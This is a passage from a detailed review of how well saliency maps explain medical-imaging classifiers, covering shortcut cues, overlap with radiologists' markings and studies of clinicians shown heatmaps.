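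Of the five methods applied to a standard ResNet-50, SHAP did best. It was very good at finding the tag but poor at finding the bright lines. SHAP scores whole regions of similar pixels, and one region can easily cover a small tag, but long thin lines cross many regions. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation did poorly. Guided backpropagation marked the cue about equally whether or not the training data had contained it.

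That comparison is weaker evidence against saliency maps than it seems. Sun and colleagues say that an ideal map should not mark the cue if the network never saw it in training. But they evaluated only images whose prediction changed when they added the cue. In those images the cue affected the output, even if the network had never learned to associate it with the disease, so a faithful map should mark it.

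The best overall results came from Attri-Net, which is itself a classifier. For each disease, it maps the changes that would move the image towards the opposite class, then bases its prediction on these maps. *Attri-Net* (2024) reports that, after training with the tag "CXR-ROOM1" on X-rays of enlarged hearts, the tag was clearly legible in the network's overall explanation for that condition. It was also faintly visible in the explanation for fluid in the lungs, although those X-rays had not been targeted. The paper suggests that the two conditions often occur together. Attri-Net is useful for someone building a new classifier, but it cannot explain an existing one.

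### Blur, brightness and colour

The third row of the table shows that the maps hardly resembled the ideal map for a blurred background. Part of the drop from the first row may come from the measure, since the ideal map for blur marks a large area and has less blank space to match. An appendix to Adebayo and colleagues' paper gives much higher values for blur, from 0.49 to 0.92, under a label the paper does not define. The values for the tag under that label are close to those in the main results. If the label refers to the same measure, the two sets of blur results contradict each other.

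Zhou and colleagues provide clearer evidence. They trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, each with one of five changes to the positive images: a watermark, blur, noise, or a shift in brightness or colour. Seventy per cent of the networks exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. For these, Zhou and colleagues calculated what share of a map's total attribution lay in the region $F$ where the change could occur:

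$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |\phi_i|}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

Since nothing outside $F$ predicted the label, the share should have been close to 100 per cent. None of the five methods, which included gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, achieved this consistently, and some methods detected certain changes better than others. SHAP did best, placing on average 69 per cent of its attribution in a region that covered 40 per cent of the image. A random map would have placed 40 per cent there. The average pixel inside the region thus received about 3.3 times as much attribution as the average pixel outside, but almost a third of the total still fell on parts of the photograph useless for the task.

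Even with a share of 100 per cent, a reader would not have known what the network was using, because, as with the tumour cells, a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. A tag is easier to discover because nobody expects a diagnosis to depend on the corner of an X-ray. If the cue is the sharpness or contrast of the lungs, a faithful map highlights the lungs, which looks reassuring even though the cue is misleading.

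### False alarms on sound networks

A map that marks a tag is evidence of a fault only if maps of sound networks don't mark it. The first row of the table therefore has to be compared with the second, and the differences are modest. They are even smaller for other images. On knee X-rays, SmoothGrad scored 0.49 for the faulty network and 0.48 for the sound one. On dog photographs, the gradient map resembled the ideal tag map more closely for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71).

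Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods can wrongly suggest that a network depends on a cue. Blank areas affect SSIM, so it is hard to say how often a reader would see the tag highlighted on the map of a network that doesn't rely on it. This effect is present in both networks' scores, so it also weakens the evidence that the maps reveal when a network does rely on the tag.

*Feature salience* (2026) compared networks trained on three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark alone would identify the animal correctly 80 per cent of the time. In the second, half of each group had the watermark, which made it useless for telling them apart. The third had no watermarks, and the networks trained on it were given watermarked images only in testing.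 The paper concludes that the salience of a feature, rather than how informative it is for the task, drives explanations.

A saliency map may also be correct to highlight a watermark that does not predict the label. If the watermark covers part of an animal's ear, a network may need to detect it to correct for its effect on the pixels. The watermark then influences the calculation without being evidence for either animal. *Feature salience* mentions this possibility, called suppression, for the version with equal proportions. A map of an X-ray could also mark a tube because the network has learned to discount it.

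### When nobody knows what to look for

In practice, someone checking a network usually doesn't know which cue to suspect and may have no image that contains it. Adebayo and colleagues simulate this situation by comparing the maps of a faulty and a sound network on images without the cue, as in the last row of the table. They conclude that the maps do not reveal the fault.

SSIM scores of 0.35 to 0.39 do not fully support that conclusion, because they mean that the two networks' maps differed considerably for three of the four methods. The difference might have come from the planted tag or from training the networks separately. Adebayo and colleagues had trained five networks of each kind, so they could have compared two sound networks to help separate these causes. Their conclusion is still plausible because a user normally has only one network and therefore no second map to compare it with.

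Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty network a median of 3 and the sound one a median of 4, whether or not they had been told about possible misleading cues. Those who saw only predictions gave the faulty network a median of 4. The maps may have made people slightly more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. The only group to give it a median of 2 had been told about the possible cues and used TCAV, a method that measures a network's dependence on a concept chosen by the user.

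*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports that explanations often contain considerable information about a network's dependence on misleading cues, but in a form that people often cannot perceive. Software might still be able to use this information.

All these experiments rely on artificial cues. Chaszczewicz (2023) warns in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that results from datasets with known answers may not carry over to real datasets. A planted tag always looks the same and strongly predicts the label, while a hospital's images may contain dozens of weak cues that a network combines with real signs of disease.

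### Markers, tubes and wires in COVID-19 models

Early in the pandemic, many research groups trained networks on X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so the networks could use any systematic difference between the sources as a shortcut. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reproduced this set-up with 408 positive X-rays, mostly from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American institution. The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

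The networks' saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently marked the shoulders and the letters that indicate the patient's left or right side. They also marked arrows and the edges of the image. The study then edited X-rays to test whether the networks relied on some of these features. The swap test described earlier confirmed that the side markers mattered. Moving the collarbone region of an X-ray up to the top border, where it appears in the positive images, also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. A highlighted collarbone can therefore be a sign that a network relies on how the patient was positioned.

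The same study trained image generators to make COVID-negative X-rays resemble positive ones and vice versa. The generators changed the haziness of the lungs, which is medically relevant, but also added or removed markers and altered the brightness of the borders. The COVID-19 networks reliably assigned the converted images to the new class. This result shows that the changes together were enough to reverse the prediction, but not how much each contributed.

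For *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models* (2024), Harkness, Frangi and colleagues trained ten networks on 20,515 X-ray examinations from across the UK and tested them on patients in Leeds and in Granada, Spain. The best network had an AUROC of 0.78 in Leeds and 0.71 in Granada. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted the lower lungs and the margins of the heart. More detailed gradient-based maps also marked heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations, which the researchers say "possibly" represent shortcuts.

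The suspicion is reasonable, since severely ill patients are more likely to have a breathing tube. But according to the methods section, the more detailed method was guided backpropagation, whose maps can resemble the output of an edge detector. Wires, tubes and letters all have sharp edges, so they might stand out even if they didn't affect the network's output.

To check this, Harkness and colleagues retrained the three best networks on X-rays cropped to the area around the lungs. The networks performed marginally worse in Leeds, which they attribute to the loss of annotations and other shortcuts outside that area. This is weak confirmation, because the best network's AUROC fell only from 0.78 to 0.77, and a network trained on different images may differ for other reasons. Cropping also left many of the tubes and wires in place. Digitally removing a tube and running the original network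 again would have tested the suspicion directly, but the study reports no such experiment.

### A cue in every part of the X-ray

X-rays can pass through the chest from front to back or from back to front. Portable scanners take the front-to-back view, often of patients too ill to stand, so the view can predict disease without being a sign of it. In Harkness and colleagues' training data, 83 per cent of the positive images and 65 per cent of the negative ones had this view. The saliency maps highlighted the margins of the heart, whose outline varies with the view, and Harkness and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks may have used the view as a shortcut. The best network also produced more false alarms on front-to-back images. But patients imaged this way tend to be sicker, so other lung diseases could have caused the false alarms.

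*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (Janizek, Erion and DeGrave, 2020) describes a network trained to recognise a radiograph's view, which it did perfectly (AUROC 1.0). Its saliency maps highlighted the side markers and printed text, but also pixels all over the image, including inside the lungs. So when a pneumonia network's map highlights the lungs, the map cannot show whether the network is using signs of pneumonia, traces of the view or both.

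Researchers can't erase the view from an X-ray as they can a tag, so Janizek and colleagues tested whether the pneumonia network's output contained information about it. They trained a second, small network to guess the view from the pneumonia score alone, and it did considerably better than chance. The small network could not guess the patient's sex from the score, although another network could recognise sex from the X-ray almost perfectly. So a network that can detect a cue doesn't necessarily use it for a diagnosis.

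This test is also limited because it shows that the score and the view are related, but not which pixels connect them. In the training data, pneumonia was nearly twice as common in back-to-front images (3.9 against 2.1 per cent), so even a perfect pneumonia detector's output would be related to the view. At those rates, however, it would predict the view with an AUROC of only about 0.51. A more serious possibility is that the score responded to other lung conditions that are more common in one view.

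Janizek and colleagues then trained a new pneumonia network, penalizing it whenever the second network could guess the view from the pneumonia score. The new network's AUROC was lower than the original's on X-rays from the same hospital system as the training data (0.747 versus 0.791), but higher on X-rays from another system (0.739 versus 0.703). This pattern would be expected if the original network had used a shortcut that worked less well at the other hospital system. The new network's saliency maps seemed more concentrated on the lungs, but Janizek and colleagues say it would be very hard to tell from the maps alone whether a network depends on the view.

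Researchers can check the data for some cues of this kind before training a diagnostic network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) trained detectors for particular cues, such as image sharpness and contrast, and tested whether their outputs separated COVID-19 X-rays from the others. The outputs separated them in COVIDx, a public collection, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. A negative result rules out only the cues that have a detector.

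### Brain scans with colour outside the brain

A map can also raise suspicion when there is no obvious cue. In *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps*, Jelitzki, Reichenbach and Windberger (2026) trained seven types of network to distinguish 101 people with schizophrenia from 91 without it. The networks had similar accuracy, with AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.85, but very different Grad-CAM maps. Four failed the study's plausibility requirement because more than half of the map's total intensity lay outside the brain. Jelitzki and colleagues conclude that some networks based their decisions primarily on areas outside the brain, and suggest that implausible maps may indicate memorisation of the dataset.

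The way they prepared the scans makes this conclusion doubtful. Software had removed the skull and other tissue around the brain, so the surrounding space should have been empty in every scan and of no use for distinguishing patients from healthy people. The boundary of the brain might distinguish them, but the mask that defined the brain area included a margin around the brain, so the boundary fell inside that area.

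Grad-CAM could have produced the colour by itself. A convolutional layer adds a constant to each filter's response, so its feature maps can be positive even where the scan is empty. Because of its averaging step, Grad-CAM can then colour these places even if the network does not use them. The paper does not discuss this possibility.

Jelitzki and colleagues also used the maps to choose which networks to study further. They kept two of the seven and found that the maps for both mainly highlighted frontal regions, in agreement with earlier research on schizophrenia. But the most significant 1 per cent of locations for the two networks did not overlap. If the four rejected networks depended on the space around the brain, changing the values there should change their predictions, but Jelitzki and colleagues report no test of this.

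## Comparisons of heatmaps with radiologists' markings

Researchers usually don't know which cues a network relies on in ordinary hospital images, but radiologists can mark where the disease is. Many studies therefore compare saliency maps with radiologists' markings. This comparison measures plausibility, though readers often take close agreement as a sign of faithfulness too.

### Overlap and hit rate

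To measure overlap, software first turns the map into a region by keeping only the pixels above a threshold. If $M$ is that region and $R$ is the radiologist's outline, their intersection over union is

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap R|}{|M \cup R|}$$

The overlap score is 0 if the thresholded heatmap and the radiologist's outline share no pixels and 1 if they are identical. The hit rate, which needs no threshold, is the share of images in which the heatmap's highest-valued pixel lies inside the outline.

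Suppose an opacity covers 400 pixels. One map marks 1,600 pixels, including the whole opacity, and peaks at the opacity's centre. Its overlap is 400/1,600 = 0.25, and it counts as a hit. A second map marks 400 pixels, 240 of them inside the opacity, but peaks just outside it. Its overlap is 240/(400 + 400 − 240) = 0.43, and it counts as a miss. The second map therefore ranks higher on overlap, while the first ranks higher on hit rate.

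A region several times larger than the radiologist's outline can't have a high overlap with it, however well centred it is. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) drew boxes around the highlighted areas of class activation maps and found that they typically had 5.9 times the area of the radiologist's box, which limits the overlap to 0.17. The overlap also depends on the threshold used to define the highlighted area. When Qiu raised the threshold from 50 to 75 per cent of each map's range, using the same maps, the share of findings with an overlap of at least 0.1 rose from 53 to 59 per cent, but the share with at least 0.5 fell from 14 to 6 per cent.

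### Seven methods and five radiologists

In October 2022, a team led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta published a test of seven saliency methods on chest X-rays with ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines on the test images. Later studies often reuse these images and outlines, known as CheXlocalize. Three other radiologists drew a second set of outlines and marked the most representative point of each finding, which gave a human benchmark for both outlines and points. The two sets of outlines agreed only moderately, with the highest average overlap, 0.72, for enlarged hearts.

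Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best of the seven methods, but its average overlap was 24.0 per cent below the human benchmark and its hit rate was 29.4 per cent below. The gap was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. For lung lesions, the overlap was 76.2 per cent below the benchmark. The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the overlap was only 0.163. A thin tube is narrower than one cell of a Grad-CAM map, so a map can mark the right cell and still score badly on both measures.

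Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that heatmaps consistently underperformed radiologists. That overstates the overlap results, because Grad-CAM beat the human benchmark on atelectasis and consolidation, with more than twice the overlap on consolidation. The size of the outlines may partly explain this. Qiu found that the benchmark outlines typically had only 68 per cent of the area of the reference outlines, so a large Grad-CAM region may have matched a large reference outline better than a tighter benchmark outline did. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' on any finding.

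The CheXlocalize team also found that overlap tended to be higher when the network was more confident, but the rank correlation was only 0.285. Part of this correlation arose because, for this analysis, the team blanked every map whose predicted probability fell below a chosen level, which set the overlap to 0 for many low-confidence predictions.

Heatmaps from newer networks still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from another hospital and tested them on 520 CheXlocalize findings. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for a DenseNet and 0.381 for a transformer, compared with 0.888 for radiologists. Results can be much better on other tasks. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT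 images* reports an average overlap of 0.72 and a hit rate of 0.91 for Grad-CAM on 912 CT images.

### How well a guess would do

The heart is in nearly the same place on every chest X-ray, so a map can closely match radiologists' markings of enlarged hearts without responding to the image. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) included such a map in their comparison in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They averaged all the radiologists' markings in the training and validation data and used the average as the map for every test image.

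They tested eight saliency methods on two public collections, one with outlines of pneumothorax (air around the lung) and one with boxes around pneumonia. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the marking, and recall is the share of the marking that the map highlights. The curve plots one against the other at every threshold, and a perfect map scores 1.

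| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest saliency method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of earlier markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Separate network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only method that significantly beat the average marking on either collection. Arun and colleagues recommend that users who want to locate disease use a network trained to do so. That is sound advice, but such a network does not explain the classifier's output.

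As a stricter control, Qiu kept each map's own box the same size but moved it elsewhere, for instance to the centre of the image. On the public collection ChestX-ray14, a moved box matched every enlarged heart under a lenient criterion, so Qiu set that finding aside. On the other seven findings, class activation maps and Grad-CAM beat the best control on only two to four, depending on the network and the measure. On CheXlocalize, they beat it on two or three of eight to ten findings. The test is hard but can be passed, since radiologists' own boxes beat the same kind of control on four to seven of seven or eight findings.

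### Agreement between retrained networks

Arun and colleagues assessed saliency maps on four criteria, one of which was location. The others were whether the map changes when the network's weights are randomized, whether two networks of the same design produce similar maps after separate training (repeatability), and whether networks of different designs produce similar maps (reproducibility). Every method failed at least one criterion.

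The pass-or-fail verdicts leave out some detail in the data. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM counts as failing on location, although its score did not differ significantly from that of the average marking. The threshold for repeatability was a structural similarity index (SSIM) of 0.5, a convention rather than a clinical requirement.

XRAI had the best repeatability, with an SSIM of 0.64 on pneumothorax and 0.84 on pneumonia. SmoothGrad had the worst, at 0.18 and 0.27. But XRAI also failed the weight test on both collections, which suggests its maps may look similar across networks because they depend mostly on the image. An edge detector, which uses only the image, would score 1.

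Low repeatability is equally ambiguous. In *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023) trained 20 networks to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in photographs of the retina. For two of their four network designs, maps from networks trained on different parts of the data had median correlations of only 0 to 0.25. Sigut and colleagues point out that faithful maps of two equally accurate networks can differ when an image contains the same information in several places.

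### Slices and sectors

In a three-dimensional scan, a map also has to highlight the right slice. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues asked a radiologist to judge 50 randomly chosen maps from each of three collections without knowing which model had produced them.

| Scans | Grad-CAM: right slice | Grad-CAM: core of the lesion | Attention: right slice | Attention: core of the lesion |
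|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 23 | 0 | 40 | 26 |
| Lung CT | 14 | 0 | 49 | 28 |
| Knee MRI | 0 | 0 | 47 | 3 |
| Total of 150 | 37 | 0 | 136 | 57 |

The Grad-CAM maps came from a convolutional network with AUROCs of 0.91 on breast MRI and 0.92 on lung CT, so a network can classify scans well while its maps never mark the core of a lesion. The attention maps came from the team's new transformer. Because both the network and the map method changed, we can't tell from the table which one caused the improvement. Müller-Franzes and colleagues acknowledge that the table is also based on only one radiologist's judgement.

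Sigut and colleagues compared maps with medical criteria instead of outlines. Glaucoma thins the rim of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the early damage is mostly in the lower and upper sectors on the temple side. The researchers divided each photograph into seven regions, six sectors of the disc and the background, and recorded which region contained most of the map's highlighted pixels. The table gives the percentages for images that the networks classified as glaucoma. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on diseased and healthy eyes, so 0.5 is chance.

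| Images | Balanced accuracy | Lower temple sector | Upper temple sector | Middle temple sector | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own test set | 0.87–0.97 | 17 | 10 | 23 | 17 |
| REFUGE | 0.85–0.89 | 14 | 7 | 22 | 24 |
| DRISHTI-GS1 | 0.79–0.85 | 13 | 10 | 26 | 15 |
| G1020 | 0.50–0.53 | 11 | 7 | 25 | 28 |

Sigut and colleagues conclude that the maps approximately matched medical criteria on their own images and stopped doing so on the three outside collections, but the decline looks more gradual. The upper sector was never prominent, even on their own images. On REFUGE, the lower sector still ranked first about twice as often in images classified as glaucoma as in those classified as healthy. On G1020, the networks performed at about chance level, so there was little reason to expect their maps to follow medical criteria. The percentages are also not adjusted for sector size, which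 favours large sectors.

### A fault in the network or in the map

A saliency map can miss a lesion because the network used something else, because the saliency method misrepresents the network, or for both reasons. The CheXlocalize paper says that its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Grad-CAM's hit rate depends on the network it is applied to. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) reports an average human hit rate of 0.814 on CheXlocalize, so the 29.4 per cent shortfall puts the original team's Grad-CAM hit rate at about 0.57. With EfficientNetV2-S, the network Wienholt and colleagues used, Grad-CAM reached only 0.376. Some of the difference may be because the original team averaged the maps of 30 trained networks.

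For some networks, the mathematics of Grad-CAM helps to narrow down why a heatmap misses a lesion. Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet averages its last feature maps before a single final layer, so Grad-CAM weights them correctly. When the heatmap's peak misses the lesion, the network may have used other evidence, or the feature-map values at the peak may depend on pixels some distance away.

MedicalPatchNet removes that second possibility. It cuts an X-ray into 64 square patches, has the same network score each patch separately, and averages the results:

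$$S = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} z_i$$

The map shows the patch scores $z_i$. Each patch can influence the output only through its own score, and the average of the map is always the class score, so the unscaled map must change whenever the class score does. Grad-CAM does not guarantee this form of map sensitivity in general. The network was nearly as accurate as an ordinary network of the same type, with an average AUROC of 0.907 against 0.908 across the ten CheXlocalize findings.

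One version of MedicalPatchNet's map had an average hit rate of 0.485, compared with 0.376 for Grad-CAM and 0.814 for the radiologists. It beat Grad-CAM on only four of the ten findings. Another version, which multiplies the patch scores by the predicted probability, averaged 0.471 but beat Grad-CAM on nine. Which method had the higher overlap score depended on which images were counted. For correctly detected findings, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.238 and the better MedicalPatchNet version scored 0.168. When missed findings and false alarms were also counted, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.054 and MedicalPatchNet scored 0.069.

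MedicalPatchNet's map shows exactly what each patch contributes, so its misses suggest that the network often finds its strongest evidence outside the radiologists' outlines. That need not be a fault. Wienholt and colleagues note that radiologists outline the whole of an enlarged heart, while a network may need only its edges. In other cases, the map does reveal a fault. The networks wrongly classified one X-ray as showing a pneumothorax, and the maps marked a chest tube, which doctors use to treat that condition.

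### Good agreement without faithfulness

If a fracture detector relies entirely on a text marker, a faithful map highlights the marker and never scores a hit. Wienholt and colleagues point out that a map highlighting bones at random would sometimes hit a fracture and so score higher.

One of the maps in Qiu's experiments compares each part of an X-ray with the same part of 1,000 other X-rays and highlights whatever is unusual, without using the classifier. Averaged over eight findings, 50 per cent of its boxes reached an overlap of 0.1 with the radiologist's box, compared with 48 per cent for class activation maps and 53 per cent for Grad-CAM. A map can therefore match radiologists' markings about as well as the standard methods do while containing no information about the network it is supposed to explain.

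Qiu then multiplied this map by the class activation map. With the combination, called PACE, 64 per cent of boxes across all findings had an overlap of at least 0.1, compared with 53 per cent for class activation maps and 57 per cent for Grad-CAM. But when Qiu covered parts of the image and recorded how the classifier's score changed, PACE matched those changes least well of the three, so choosing a method by its overlap would have meant choosing the least faithful one.

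A map that closely overlaps an opacity does not show that the predicted probability of pneumonia would fall if the opacity disappeared. Even MedicalPatchNet's map does not show how far the probability would fall. If an edit affects only patch $k$ and changes its score from $z_k$ to $z_k'$, the class score changes by $(z_k' - z_k)/64$. The original map shows $z_k$, but finding $z_k'$ requires running the network on the edited patch.

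### Well-placed maps and wrong diagnoses

A doctor using a heatmap has no reference outline to compare it with and wants to know whether the diagnosis is right. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the position of the colour helps show this. They divided the share of a map's colour inside the chest region by the region's share of the image. If the region covers half the image and contains 80 per cent of the colour, the result is 1.6.

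Between 47 and 66 per cent of the findings their networks reported were false alarms, depending on the network and the hospital. For the DenseNet, the median concentration was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct findings and false alarms. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct findings from false alarms by the concentration and by the network's confidence.

| Hospital data | Concentration of the Grad-CAM map in the chest | Network's confidence |
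|---|---|---|
| Training hospital, USA | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford, USA | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Two hospitals in Hanoi, Vietnam | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The concentration of the heatmaps was uninformative at the two American sites and somewhat informative in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues also built an error detector from measures of confidence and adjusted it at the training hospital. Adding concentration never improved the detector meaningfully, and for the DenseNet it made the detector worse in Hanoi. After accounting for confidence, false alarms had slightly more concentrated maps than correct findings at the training hospital, while the reverse was true in Hanoi.

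Nearly all the DenseNet's heatmaps were concentrated in the chest, but this is a much looser criterion than overlap with a lesion. Overlap can't be measured for a false alarm, because there is no lesion for a radiologist to outline. Doctors therefore can't learn from hit rates and overlap on diseased images how to recognise a false alarm from its heatmap.

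## Studies of clinicians who are shown heatmaps

The position of the colour on Chapagai and colleagues' heatmaps did little to distinguish correct findings from false alarms. Doctors might tell them apart better than a single measure of position does, because they also see the X-ray and know the patient's history. To test this, researchers have to show clinicians heatmaps and check whether they accept the model's correct predictions and reject its wrong ones.

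Many studies measure whether clinicians like the maps or trust the model more, which is easier than measuring diagnostic accuracy. Neither result implies better diagnoses, since doctors can like a map that doesn't improve their diagnoses or trust a model more when it is wrong. Even a study of accuracy needs a group that sees the model's prediction without a map, to separate the map's effect from the prediction's.

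### A deliberately biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. They assessed two patients without AI, then six with AI predictions, of which three sets came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

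One biased model predicted a high probability of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted bones, which lose density with age, instead of the lungs.

Without AI, the participants' accuracy was 73.0 per cent. The table gives the change from that level in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

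| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

When the model was biased, heatmaps improved clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps did not mitigate the harm, which is slightly too strong because the interval includes a recovery of more than half the lost accuracy. Still, the best estimate is that about four fifths of the loss remained, even though the maps showed the fault about as clearly as a heatmap can. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice the fault and disregard the predictions.

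The maps in this experiment apparently did highlight what the model was using, so the problem was how participants used them. Some may not have known what a heatmap over the bones meant. Others may have thought the map was wrong, which would be understandable, since Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong organ even when the network has used the right one. Radiologists might have done better, and a web survey differs from treating patients.

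### More agreement or better judgement

Heatmaps can raise accuracy without helping anyone to tell good predictions from bad ones. Suppose that a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in a share $r$ of cases, and that doctors adopt its answer with probability $a$, whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy is then

$$r\,a + (1-r)(1-a)$$

If the model is right 80 per cent of the time and heatmaps raise the doctors' agreement with it from 85 to 95 per cent, their accuracy rises from 71 to 77 per cent. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, the same increase in agreement lowers their accuracy from 43 to 41 per cent. A study therefore has to report results separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

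In 2022, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was right on six and wrong on two. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that supposedly supported the advice, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians shown boxes were correct in 92.8 per cent of cases and those shown comparison X-rays in 85.3 per cent. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 per cent respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians shown boxes also agreed with the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong.

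This looks like more agreement with the advice rather than better judgement. Every group received an explanation with the advice, so the experiment cannot show whether boxes are better than no explanation. The boxes were plausible and made physicians more willing to agree, but radiologists had drawn them by hand, so they had no connection to any network's calculation.

A larger experiment, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, also used explanations made by hand. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) report in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* that heatmaps, with or without added numerical information, did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions.

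Doctors may also fail to examine an explanation when they most need it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), physicians assessed six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis and received safe or unsafe AI recommendations. Ud Din and colleagues report that the physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. The decisions concerned fluids and blood-pressure drugs, so the result may not apply to heatmaps on scans.

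### Separating the map from the prediction

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent when they saw Grad-CAM maps, and that their reading time fell by about a quarter. They had already assessed the same 912 images without maps, so familiarity may have helped. A heatmap can also reveal that the network has found something suspicious, so the higher accuracy may come largely from the network's prediction.

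Ud Din and colleagues summarise a study that measured the effect of heatmaps separately from that of AI predictions. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans and were right 82.5 per cent of the time without AI, 87.7 per cent with a prediction alone, and 88.5 per cent with a prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The map accounted for 0.8 of the 6.0 percentage points gained, which was not statistically significant. Of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed because of the maps, 31 per cent were incorrect.

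Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, reversed the usual order by showing the heatmap before the prediction. They tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. Each received three of 21 examinations of arms and hands and decided whether they showed a pathology, first unaided, then with a heatmap, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Rainey and colleagues wanted to study a poorly functioning AI, and theirs was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. The table gives the participants' accuracy in per cent.

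| Examinations | Unaided | After the heatmap | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2 | 49.2 | 62.6 |
| AI wrong | 62.3 | 58.8 | 57.5 |
| With a pathology | 62.7 | 58.5 | 70.3 |
| Without a pathology | 47.8 | 48.6 | 53.4 |

The heatmap did not help when the AI was right. It significantly lowered accuracy on examinations with a pathology. The drop was mostly among students, whose accuracy fell from 63.3 to 50.7 per cent, compared with a fall from 68.4 to 64.5 per cent among qualified radiographers.

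One reason may be that the participants did not yet know what the AI had concluded. A bright patch on a wrist could mark evidence of a fracture or the area that led the network to call the wrist normal. But no group looked at the images a second time without a heatmap, so some of the changes may come from being asked again. Unaided, the participants were also right only about 52 per cent of the time, less than the 57 per cent they would have scored by answering "no pathology" for every examination. Many used their phones, whose screens are much worse than clinical displays.

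Rainey and colleagues also asked about trust on a scale from 0 to 5. Trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. That was a sensible response to a poor AI, but its wrong diagnoses still lowered participants' accuracy.

### What clinicians think of the maps

Clinicians often approve of the heatmaps they are shown. For *PulmoX-Net* (2026), a chest X-ray model, clinicians reviewed 100 maps and gave them an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5, but all 100 came from images the model had classified correctly. For *Explainable transfer learning ensemble AI model for lung ultrasound pneumothorax detection* (2026), five experts reviewed maps for the whole test set and judged 84.2 per cent of the highlighted areas clinically relevant. The paper suggests that this enhances trust, but the experts rated only plausibility.

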